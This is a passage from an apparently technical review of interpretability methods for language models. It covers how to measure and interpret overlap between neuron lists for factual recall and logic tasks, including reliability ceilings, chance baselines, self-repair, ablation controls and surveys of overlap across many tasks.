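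Pandere and colleagues used exact hypergeometric tests, but their tables report two different probabilities for an overlap of 8 heads out of 10 in the Llama model. One is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, the probability of sharing 8 or more heads, which is the correct test. The other is 1 × 10⁻¹⁸, which matches the probability of sharing 9 or more. Both are small enough that the conclusion stands, but the same error would matter more in a neuron study. For two lists of 100 neurons that share a single neuron, it would reduce the reported probability from 2% to 0.02%.

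### The reliability ceiling

A researcher can estimate how much noise limits the overlap by splitting one task's prompts into two halves, ranking the neurons separately on each half, and counting how many neurons appear in both top-100 lists. This count is the task's reliability ceiling. If the two halves of the recall prompts share only 20 neurons, it would be unreasonable to expect the recall and logic lists to share 80.

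Suppose each list contains 100 neurons. The lists from two halves of the recall prompts share 20 neurons, and the lists from two halves of the logic prompts share 45. Given this noise, the ceiling for the overlap between recall and logic is about the square root of 20 × 45, which is 30 neurons. If the recall and logic lists share 6 neurons, their overlap is 6% of each list, or 20% of the ceiling.

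The square root comes from a standard inequality. Let pᵢ be the probability that neuron i makes the recall list when the researcher uses a fresh set of prompts, and qᵢ the same probability for logic. Two independent recall lists share Σpᵢ² neurons on average, two logic lists share Σqᵢ², and one list of each kind shares Σpᵢqᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σpᵢqᵢ ≤ √(Σpᵢ² · Σqᵢ²)

so the expected overlap between the tasks can't exceed the square root. Psychologists use a similar correction when they correlate two unreliable tests. The limit applies only if all the lists come from the same number of prompts, because a list based on half the prompts is noisier than one based on all of them.

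Zero overlap is almost no evidence of separate circuits when the ceiling is low. If the ceiling is 2, two lists for the same circuit share two neurons on average, but they can share none up to about 13% of the time (exp(−2)). That chance is lower if a few neurons make the list nearly every time. A researcher who hadn't measured the ceiling could therefore mistake poor measurements of a single circuit for separate recall and logic circuits.

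For longer lists, chance overlap also has to come off both numbers:

(observed overlap − chance overlap) / (ceiling − chance overlap)

With lists of 1,000 neurons, an observed overlap of 60, a layer-matched chance overlap of 9 and a ceiling of 300, the overlap exceeds chance by 51 neurons out of a possible 291, or about 18%.

### Measured ceilings

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give a ceiling for overlap between sets of edges, the connections between model components. They kept the top 5% of edges for each set of prompts. Circuits from two halves of the same prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.580, which means they shared about 73% of their edges. Two random sets of that size would have an index of 0.026 and share about 5%.

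They also compared circuits for versions of the same task that differed in wording, vocabulary or the number of items to keep track of. The average Jaccard index ranged from 0.30 to 0.66 depending on the task, the model and the kind of change, so the circuits shared between 46% and 80% of their edges. The lowest value came from GPT-2 Small, when names such as Mary and John were replaced with "Person X" and "Person Y". Several of the averages are above 0.580, so 0.580 can't be the ceiling for every task, and recall and logic would each need their own ceiling.

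The study also gives a reason not to use overlap to measure whether two circuits do the same job. Rai and colleagues tested whether the circuit for one version of a task could reproduce the model's behaviour on another version. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs in which both circuits worked on each other's prompts and 0.55 for pairs in which only one did. It was 0.45 when neither worked, but this was true of only seven of the 136 pairs.

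In one task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read a list of eight objects in lettered boxes and had to name the object in a given box. The circuits for the first and last objects had a Jaccard index of 0.41, far above chance. On questions about the last object, the circuit for that object reproduced 93% of the model's preference for the right answer, but the circuit for the first object reproduced only 27%.

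A high ceiling (close agreement between lists from random halves of the same prompts) doesn't guarantee that a list describes a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues combined equal numbers of addition problems and questions about boxes, and looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 means that it fully reproduces the model's behaviour. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. If a researcher split the mixed prompts at random, each half would contain the same mixture, so the two circuits could agree closely. A set of recall prompts about capitals, languages and birthdays could also produce a repeatable list, even if the model retrieves each kind of fact differently.

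The highest published neuron overlap here comes from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*. They split GSM8K, which contains primary-school maths problems, into two parts and identified the important neurons in Llama2-7B for each part. The two sets of neurons overlapped by 96.42%. Across five datasets and three models, the overlap ranged from 84% to 98%, although each set held less than 0.3% of the model's neurons.

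These numbers come from different kinds of comparison, so they do not show that neurons are more reliable units than edges. The 96.42% compares two parts of one dataset, whereas the range from 0.30 to 0.66 compares different versions of a task. The 96.42% is also the average share of each set that lies in the other, and the corresponding Jaccard index is 93.08%. The proper counterpart in Rai and colleagues' study is 0.580, but the selection rules still differ. Rai and colleagues took a fixed share of edges, while Huang and colleagues selected every neuron whose score was far enough from the average.

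The scores also differ. Like Dai and colleagues, Huang and colleagues used zero as the baseline instead of a matched prompt, so general-purpose neurons can score high on both parts of the dataset. In their ablation experiment, the unmodified Llama2-7B had 0.00% accuracy on GSM8K. The same neurons therefore came up repeatedly for problems the model couldn't solve, which suggests that they have more to do with producing maths text than with reaching the right answer.

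The same study shows why a researcher needs both a chance level and a ceiling. In Llama2-7B, the neurons for the maths dataset GSM8K overlapped by 40% with those for a dataset of text labelled by emotion. This is more than 200 times chance, since random sets of the same sizes would overlap by less than 0.2%. But the ceiling is about 97%, so most of the neurons that could have been shared were not. It is therefore fair to say that maths and emotion share neurons, and also that they use mostly different ones. The neurons for a dataset of movie reviews, which also tests the recognition of feelings, overlapped with the emotion neurons by only 43%, hardly more than the maths neurons did.

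Lists for single facts are much less repeatable. Huang and colleagues wrote each of 1,000 facts in five ways and applied Dai and colleagues' method for finding knowledge neurons to GPT-J. In the main experiment, the neurons for two wordings of the same fact overlapped by 37.3% on average, though the paper's introduction gives 27.5%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a similar contrast between single prompts and whole tasks. It selected the top 10% of neurons for each prompt, then identified those selected for at least half of a task's 1,000 prompts. These made up a median of 3.9% of the neurons selected for a given prompt, compared with 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks. This suggests that a neuron list based on a few dozen prompts could be very noisy, but it isn't a reliability ceiling, because an average over many prompts can be stable even when individual prompts vary a lot.

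Ceilings also depend on how the researcher repeats the measurement. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled the same set of prompts with replacement and found an average Jaccard index of 0.561 between the resulting edge circuits. When they generated new datasets instead, the average was 0.790. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it scores at least 0.8 under resampling. The resampled sets share many prompts, so the 0.561 doesn't measure agreement on fresh examples.

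If the recall and logic lists come from different scoring methods, the ceiling could be even lower. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied integrated gradients and relevance patching to the same tasks, and the two resulting sets of neurons had a Jaccard index of 0.16.

### Measures without a single cut-off

Any top-k comparison depends on k. In the invented lists from the start of this section, the first neurons differ, so the overlap at k = 1 is zero. It is 1/2 at k = 2, 2/3 at k = 3, 1/2 at k = 4 and 2/5 at k = 5. Reporting only one of these values could make the lists look completely separate or mostly the same.

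An overlap curve avoids this by showing the shared fraction at every k, ideally next to the chance level and the ceiling. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis at several thresholds from 0.05% to 5% of neurons for the same reason. The results from Pandere and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. These are the Jaccard indices for the most important edges before and after instruction tuning:

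| Model | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to count any value above 0.6 as high. All three models exceed 0.6 with the top 10 edges, only Llama does with the top 50, and none does with the top 1,000. They used the top 50 but also published the values for the other cutoffs, so readers can judge how much the result depends on that choice.

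Rank-biased overlap turns the whole curve into one number and gives more weight to the top of the lists. If x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the shared fractions at k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it is

(1 − p) · (x₁ + p·x₂ + p²·x₃ + …)

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. A smaller p puts more weight on the first few places. Pandere and colleagues used p = 0.9, which gives about 86% of the weight to the first ten places. That suits a circuit with ten important heads. In a comparison of 1,000 neurons it would ignore nearly all of them, and p would have to be about 0.999 to spread the weight over the full list.

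Kendall's tau uses the complete rankings. It takes every possible pair of units, and subtracts the fraction that the two rankings put in opposite orders from the fraction that they put in the same order. The result is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. (Pandere and colleagues used a version that adjusts for ties.)

Tau works reasonably well for a few hundred heads, but it has a serious weakness for neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, and fewer than 0.5% of them include one of the top 1,000 neurons for a given task. Tau would therefore mostly reflect how the two tasks rank neurons that have almost no effect on either. It could be close to zero even if recall and logic had the same top neurons, or well above zero simply because neurons in later layers score higher on both tasks.

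Rank-biased overlap and tau can also conflict on real data. In Pandere and colleagues' study, Qwen's edges had the lowest rank-biased overlap of the three models (0.53, against 0.83 for the other two) but the highest tau (0.70). Instruction tuning had changed which of Qwen's edges were at the top while leaving most of the ranking in a similar order. Rank-biased overlap would be more relevant to the hypothesis about recall and logic, which concerns the most important neurons.

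## What zero overlap would and would not establish

Suppose a researcher ranks the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by their measured effect on recall prompts, ranks them again for logic prompts, and finds that the top 2,000 in each ranking have no neurons in common. Two random lists of that length would share about nine. If fresh prompts for the same task also produce nearly the same list, neither chance nor noise explains the result. In this model and with this scoring method, the neurons with the largest measured effects on these recall prompts are different from those with the largest effects on these logic prompts.

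Zero overlap would be a substantial finding. It would rule out, for example, a group of all-purpose neurons that dominates both tasks. But it would not establish that recall and reasoning can be removed separately or that they are independent modules, because several ordinary arrangements of neurons would give zero overlap in a model where neither is true.

### A shared remainder

Suppose each task has 10 neurons of its own, each supplying 2% of the model's preference for the right answer. Both tasks also use the same 800 neurons, which supply 0.1% each. The two top-10 lists have no neurons in common, yet the shared neurons supply 80% of the preference on each task. The top-810 lists contain 820 different neurons and share 800 of them, a Jaccard index of 0.98.

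An overlap curve would reveal the shared neurons only if it extended to a large enough k. These neurons all have the same score. If they appear in random order in each list, the lists would usually still have no overlap at k = 20, but they would share about 10 neurons at k = 100 and about 200 at k = 410.

Ablation could also mislead the researcher. Ablating the 10 private recall neurons would remove 20% of the effect for recall and none of the effect for logic, and ablating the private logic neurons would do the reverse. The model would still have both abilities, even though these results look like a double dissociation. For example, a logit difference of 5 for "Paris" would fall to 4, and the model would still answer "Paris". If the effects add up, removing recall completely would mean ablating all 810 of its neurons, which would also remove 80% of the effect for logic.

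An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of each task its list accounts for. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measure this in two ways. They set all the neurons outside a list to their average values and measure how much of the model's preference remains, then do the same with the neurons on the list. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token, gave nearly perfect results on both tests. In a task like that, the neurons outside the list account for little that could be shared with another task. In the invented example, the top-10 lists would preserve only 20% of the preference.

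Lists of any length could still miss neurons that both tasks need, because comparing minimal pairs leaves out any neuron with the same activation on both prompts. For example, a neuron that makes nouns more likely at the end of a prompt might have the same activation for France and Italy, and for blints and wugs. Setting it to zero could spoil both tasks by making the model continue with "the" instead of an answer, even though the neuron is in neither list.

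### Backup units and self-repair

A neuron can also score low because another neuron carries the same information and can replace it. If recall and logic both relied on such a pair, ablating the two neurons together would make the model fail at both tasks, but neither neuron would appear in either list.

Language models can compensate for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. In many cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than before, which they called the Hydra effect.

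Late MLP blocks also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the model's most likely answer, and they lowered it less when the ablation had already weakened that answer. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so an ablation that should have lowered the logit by 1.0 would lower it by only about 0.3. The developers had trained this model without dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, so dropout does not explain the compensation. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding that a component is unimportant just because ablating it has little effect.

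Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads rather than whole attention layers. They tested several model families on ordinary text instead of factual prompts and still found self-repair in many later layers. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

They traced perhaps 30% of the repair to the step that rescales the residual stream before the model produces its output. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream's vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Another part came from small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of what a head adds. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

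Rushing and Nanda don't think this prevents ablation from finding important components. A few components have far larger effects than the rest, so they usually stay at the top even if ablation greatly underestimates them. That supports trusting the two lists, but ablation could still miss backups shared by both tasks, because these may have almost no effect until another component fails.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant unit, in which case no ranking based on these measures can tell them apart. Its main example is a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. Removing all three lowers the logit difference between "Mary"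 and "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects would suggest. An earlier study of the same circuit, *Copy Suppression* (2023), attributed 39% of the compensation to two heads that normally oppose the copying.

Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each head's ablation effect before and after they remove the three main heads, then ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. The method did less well in 12 tests on four mechanisms, where its rankings agreed only weakly with a direct measure of repair (a mean rank agreement of 0.12, where 1 would be perfect). All of these experiments used attention heads. For recall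 and logic, a researcher could ablate each task's top neurons, rank the remaining ones again, and check whether the same neurons had become important for both.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that backups switch on at all. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they argue that the compensating units were active from the start. They weakened an important neuron's signal in steps, rather than deleting the neuron, and measured the response of 81 later units, including MLP neurons, in four models. In 68 of those units, the contribution to the answer changed roughly in proportion to the signal, with no sign of a threshold at which the unit switched on. Fifty-two of these worked against the important neuron, so weakening its signal also weakened their opposition.

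If this is right, many compensating units should have negative scores in the intact model, and a positive-only ranking would drop them. However, the evidence comes mainly from one true/false task, and the study chose its units because their outputs favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The backup heads in GPT-2 small also seem to be partly active before the removal. By Gong and colleagues' own measurements, these heads together directly added 0.57 to the logit difference before the removal and 1.68 after it. A ranking of the intact model would still greatly understate how much they can contribute.

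### The choice of unit

Recall and logic could use separate neurons inside the same MLP blocks, and very different tasks often share most of their blocks. The amount of sharing also depends on the kind of unit. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1% of units for mathematical reasoning, for writing code and for general text. The Jaccard index across all three lists was 0.085 for MLP neurons but 0.264 for the output channels of attention layers. Both are far above the roughly 0.00003 expected by chance.

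A more basic objection is that neurons may be the wrong axes to measure along. Picture an MLP block with two neurons, and plot their activations on a graph, neuron 1 across and neuron 2 up. At first, the recall signal lies along the horizontal axis and the logic signal along the vertical one. Each signal changes by 2 between the prompts of a pair, and each unit of change adds 1 to the logit difference. Now turn both signals by 45 degrees, so that each one lies halfway between the neurons' axes. A change of 2 in either signal now changes both activations by about 1.41. The gradient for each neuron is about 0.71 in size, so each neuron scores 1:

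| | Score of neuron 1 | Score of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, before the turn | 2 | 0 |
| Logic, before the turn | 0 | 2 |
| Recall, after the turn | 1 | 1 |
| Logic, after the turn | 1 | 1 |

The overlap has gone from zero to complete, but the two signals are still at right angles, so a researcher could remove either one without changing the other by deleting its direction instead of a neuron. Kean and Boix-Adsera did something similar when they removed a model's judgement of logical validity. High neuron overlap therefore doesn't show that two abilities are inseparable.

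The usual reply is that a network's neurons are not arbitrary axes, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (2, −2) into (2, 0). If we first rotate (2, −2) by 45 degrees, we get (2.83, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (2, −2). The results differ, so rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP block's output, where no such function applies.

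This is a good reason to measure neurons rather than an arbitrary set of directions. But it doesn't guarantee that recall and logic will use different neurons, since a real network could have the arrangement in the bottom half of the table. The reply also doesn't apply to the planning study that found no overlap between two lists of 50 units, because those units were coordinates of a block's output rather than neurons.

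### Disjoint but dependent

Two steps can have zero overlap in their neurons even when the second depends completely on the first. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first retrieve Texas and then Austin. Arora and colleagues traced questions of this type in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as going from a city to its state. They could change the model's answer by altering these neurons' activations. The neurons for the second step may be entirely different from those for the first, but they can't lead to Austin unless something earlier has supplied Texas.

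Ablation can reveal this dependence, but only if the researcher ablates each step's neurons separately. Ablating the second-step neurons disrupts the capital but not the state, which makes the steps look independent, while ablating the first-step neurons disrupts both.

Han and colleagues propose a similar sequence on a larger scale, in which language processing in early layers prepares the input for later reasoning. Yet when they ablated the top language neurons, accuracy in the other three domains fell by less than 0.5% on average. Perhaps the neurons used to choose between "is" and "are" are not the ones used to interpret a question about physics. The small drop shows that reasoning barely depends on those particular neurons, but it may still depend on other neurons that process language.

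### Overlap without a shared mechanism

A positive overlap can also mislead. Ahmad and colleagues asked four models whether factual statements were true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a single neuron in layer 18 accounted for 53% of the model's preference for the right verdict. In each of the other three models, two neurons accounted for 54% to 57%. The Llama neuron's output raises the logits of "true" and "yes" and lowers that of "false".

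If a researcher used true/false questions to test both recall and logic, a neuron that helps the model choose between "true" and "false" would probably rank near the top of both lists. This overlap would arise because both tasks end in a verdict, and the model might still retrieve facts and apply premises in completely different ways. A third task could test this, such as a true/false question about whether a given word appears in the prompt. If the shared neurons also appear in the third list, they probably have more to do with the answer format than with recall or logic.

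Larger units, such as attention heads, raise the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that earlier studies took shared components as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. In Llama-3.2-3B, it found three heads in the circuits for all six of its tasks. One put 7.9 times as much attention on the start-of-text marker as on the body of the prompt, which doesn't look like a step in solving any particular task.

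### What to measure alongside overlap

Neither separate removal nor independent modules follows from the lists alone, so the researcher has to ablate each list and test both abilities. These invented accuracies would support separate removal:

| Neurons ablated | Recall | Logic (yes/no) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 85% |
| Top recall neurons | 5% | 84% |
| Top logic neurons | 89% | 52% |
| Matched random neurons | 89% | 84% |

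Zero overlap is evidence that the two tasks use separate neurons only if ablating the neurons on each list seriously damages that list's own task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablating the neuron circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John left accuracy on those sentences unchanged. If ablating that circuit had also left logic unharmed, the result would not have shown whether the two tasks are separate.

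A unit that appears in only one task's list may still matter for other tasks. The same study ablated the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. For most tasks, this harmed performance on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

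Removing the random neurons in the last row shows how much damage comes from removing any set of that size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* drew its random sets from outside the circuit and matched them in size and unit type. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) similarly used matched random ablation in models that process both images and text. It sorted the top neurons for four tasks into 15 groups by which tasks used them. Matched random ablation helped control for group size, since a large group might do more damage simply because it is large.

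Random neurons are a weak control, though, because most of them do very little. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control to test their method of finding backups. From 5,000 random sets of three attention heads, they chose the 16 most similar to the real set in depth, in how much their removal damaged the task, and in overall effect on the output. Removing these sets instead of the real one did not expose the known backups. For recall and logic, the equivalent control would be a set of neurons whose removal damages a third task as much as removing the recall neurons damages recall.

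Showing that recall and logic are independent modules would take stronger evidence than the table provides. The researcher could ablate longer and longer lists of recall neurons, ranking the remaining neurons again each time to catch backups, until recall fails completely. If logic still works at that point, and recall still works when the same procedure is applied to logic neurons, the two are unlikely to share a large set of neurons outside the original lists. Measuring the logit difference as well as accuracy would help, because the logit difference can shrink a lot before the model's answer changes.

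The result should also hold for several versions of each task. A simple design has four sets of prompts, with recall and logic each in fill-in-the-blank and yes/no formats. If the model uses separate neurons for recall and logic, the lists of top causal neurons for the two recall sets should share more neurons with each other than either shares with the logic list in the same format, and ablating the neurons on one recall list should damage recall in both formats. If the lists group by format instead, the original zero overlap may have come from comparing prompts answered with a city to prompts answered with yes or no.

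Finally, one model may have an arrangement that others lack. Han and colleagues ran their ablations on all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Results were similar whether they set neurons to zero, to their averages or to their values on the alternative prompt. They also tested GPT-2, which performs no better than chance on their reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, they found separate neurons for language and everything else, but not for the three kinds of reasoning. This makes it less likely that differences in vocabulary alone produced the divisions among kinds of reasoning in the larger models. A comparison of recall and logic could use the same check, with a model that can recall the capitals but can't solve the syllogisms.

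## Surveys of neuron overlap across many tasks

Three surveys compare the parts of a language model that matter for different tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han and colleagues, compares neurons across 46 tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Li and Subramani, compares both neurons and larger components across six tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), compares the connections between components across ten tasks. It is the only one with a clean test of factual recall, but it doesn't measure neurons. None compares recall with logic neuron by neuron, but they give some idea of how much overlap to expect between two unlike abilities.

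### Overlap among 46 tasks

Han and colleagues chose their tasks to match four networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain, for language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. They tested six open models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they used attribution patching to estimate every neuron's effect at the last token, then listed the top 0.1% of neurons.

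The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, each task's list has 2,294 neurons. Based on that model's own averages, two tasks share roughly 480 neurons if they are in the same domain and roughly 150 if they are not.

The pattern held in all six models, where the index ranged from 11.1% to 14.2% within domains and from 2.3% to 3.5% between them. A clustering algorithm that used only the overlap figures nearly recovered the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

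Formal reasoning strongly influences the averages because it has 20 of the 46 tasks and supplies 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. If every domain counted equally, the overlap within domains would be about 11%. Many of the formal reasoning pairs also compare nearly identical tasks. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are variations on adding and subtracting or multiplying and dividing, with two or three numbers, in digits or in words. Only six of the 190 pairs compare two logic tasks.

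### Overlap compared with chance

Han and colleagues conclude that the domains rely on "largely distinct sets of neurons". This is true for the top 0.1%, where a Jaccard index of 3.0% means that about 94% of the neurons in each list are not in the other. But two random lists of that size would have an index of about 0.05%, so tasks from different domains share about 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance.

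Han and colleagues repeated the measurement with shorter and longer lists. The last column below is calculated from the formula for random lists and is not from their paper.

| Neurons in each list | Within domains | Across domains | Ratio | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.025% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

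With the longest lists, two tasks in the same domain share about a quarter of their neurons and two tasks in different domains share nearly a fifth, so the domains hardly look separate. Han and colleagues infer that the most specialised neurons are at the top of each ranking, and that longer lists add weaker neurons that many tasks use. This pattern would be expected if each task had a few neurons of its own and shared the many others.

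Some of the increase is due to chance overlap, which rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom. The chance level also assumes that the top neurons could be in any layer. For the 5% lists, it would be 5.3% if they were all in the same half of the layers, and 11% if they were all in the same quarter, slightly more than the 10.2% that Han and colleagues observed. This correction matters much less for the 0.1% lists. Even if all of those neurons were in the same quarter of the layers, tasks in different domains would still overlap about 15 times as much as chance predicts.

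### What the ablations changed

Han and colleagues tested whether the listed neurons affect behaviour by ablating the neurons for one task while the model did another. For example, the model might answer a syllogism while the neurons listed for addition are ablated. Each of these neurons is given the activation it would have on the alternative version of the syllogism, which has a different answer. If the model relies on those neurons for the syllogism, it should give the wrong answer.

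Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The results for each domain were:

| Domain ablated | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Points lost on the domain's other tasks | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
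| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Comparing the last two columns is a stricter test than comparing against random neurons, because both losses come from the same neurons, which strongly affect some task.

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating social neurons lowered performance on other social tasks by 7.9 points, but ablating neurons from other domains also lowered performance on social tasks by 3.7 points. Social neurons did not do significantly more damage to social tasks than to tasks outside their domain (p = 0.074), or significantly more damage to social tasks than other neurons did (p = 0.146). The overlap within the social domain was significant, so a group of tasks can have distinctive top neurons without clear evidence that those neurons have a distinctive effect.

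The size of the effect also depends heavily on the replacement values. In Qwen2.5-32B, giving the formal-reasoning neurons their values from the alternative prompt lowered performance on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 points when they were set to their averages and 6.2 when they were set to zero. For physical reasoning, the corresponding drops were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points. With averages or zeros, performance in other domains fell by at most 1.3 points, which was still less than the same-domain drops.

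Han and colleagues point out that values from the alternative prompt mislead the model because they carry information that favours the wrong answer. Averages and zeros only withhold information, and the model kept most of its accuracy when they were used. The headline figures therefore show that a small set of neurons can steer the model's answers on one kind of task while hardly affecting others. They are much weaker evidence that deleting those neurons would remove formal reasoning. Deletion might do more damage to the task used to select the neurons, since the averaged results leave out each task's effect on itself.

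Ablating more neurons does more damage but is less selective. Again using misleading values, ablating the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B caused a loss of 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

Han and colleagues also give one example of free writing, in which they asked the same model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. When they zeroed the top 5% of language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors, and when they zeroed the physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong. They call this a double dissociation, but a single example can only illustrate the idea.

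### Controls for ability and vocabulary

Tasks in the same domain use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. A model might therefore use the same neurons for tasks in the same domain without doing any physical or social reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways.

First, they made the comparison with GPT-2 small described earlier. That model got both prompts of a pair right 77% of the time for language, but only 3% of the time for formal reasoning, 5% for physical reasoning and 9% for social reasoning. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse on the reasoning domains because it tended to prefer the same answer for both prompts. Its neuron overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but most of this difference came from the language tasks. Without those tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6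 and was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

This suggests that the divisions among kinds of reasoning appear only in models that can reason. But GPT-2 small has only 36,864 neurons, so its top 0.1% contains just 37. Lists that short could easily be too noisy to show any grouping, especially when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts in a pair. A large model that fails the tasks, such as an early training checkpoint of one of the six, would be a better comparison.

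Second, they measured how similar the prompts were as text and repeated the clustering with those similarity scores. The best text measure, which uses sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a whole sentence), scored 0.39 at recovering the four domains, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. Simple word counts scored 0.12, and the input vectors from Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.04.

They also used regression to test whether tasks in the same domain overlap more than their wording would predict. Same-domain tasks did overlap more, whichever of the four text measures the regression included. The domain coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 for three of the measures but only 0.14 for sentence embeddings, so similar meaning accounts for a good part of the overlap within domains, though not all of it.

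Neither control deals separately with the format of the answer, though this may matter little in a survey whose domains each contain several formats.

Han and colleagues also suggest that the separation keeps computations from interfering with each other, both when the model answers a question and when training changes its weights. The survey doesn't test this explanation. Brains have another reason to activate few neurons at a time, which is to save energy, but nothing in a language model's training penalises active neurons. If preventing interference is the reason, recall and logic should separate too, since many questions require both at once.

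### Logic and facts in the 46 tasks

The battery has four logic tasks and no factual-recall domain. Two use syllogisms and two use propositional logic, which deals with "if", "or" and "not". Each type appears once in ordinary English and once in symbols.

Three of these four tasks have minimal pairs that may miss the inference. In one, the prompt says that U or W is true and that U is false, then asks which is right, W or not-W. The alternative prompt has the same premises but asks which is wrong. In both cases, the model has to work out that W is true. A neuron that represents this conclusion could have the same activation on both prompts and so score zero. The neurons that score well are those that respond to the difference between "right" and "wrong" and use it to select an answer.

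In the fourth task, the inference does change with the prompt. The model gets premises about chefs, doctors and writers, and must judge whether it follows that "some writers are not chefs" or, in the other version, that all writers are not chefs. But the published averages combine all four tasks with arithmetic and code, so they don't show whether neurons for this syllogism resemble those for the "right" and "wrong" questions.

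Some tasks in the battery require stored knowledge, but no domain isolates it. One language task asks the model to continue "sapphires, and other" with "gems", which it can do only if it has learned that sapphires are gems. The physical tasks also require facts, such as that charcoal absorbs light and polished steel reflects it. Physical reasoning had the highest overlap with other domains, at 4.7%, but there is no way to tell whether knowledge, reasoning or something else was responsible.

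The survey therefore gives no overlap figure for recall and logic. It shows only that, in large models, kinds of task as different as grammar and arithmetic have mostly different top neurons, with some overlap.

### Neurons compared with larger components

Li and Subramani asked whether the same units matter for different examples of a task, and whether those units matter more for that task than for others. They studied five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were:

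- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- completing sentences like the one about Mary and John
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt
- ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science exam questions
- ARC Challenge, a harder set from the same source

Their circuit for a task consists, as described earlier, of the units that rank in the top 10% for at least half of its prompts. "Reuse" is the share of an average prompt's top units that belong to this circuit. They also calculated a specificity gap for each task A:

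gap = (accuracy lost on A after ablating A's circuit) − (average accuracy lost on A after ablating each other task's circuit)

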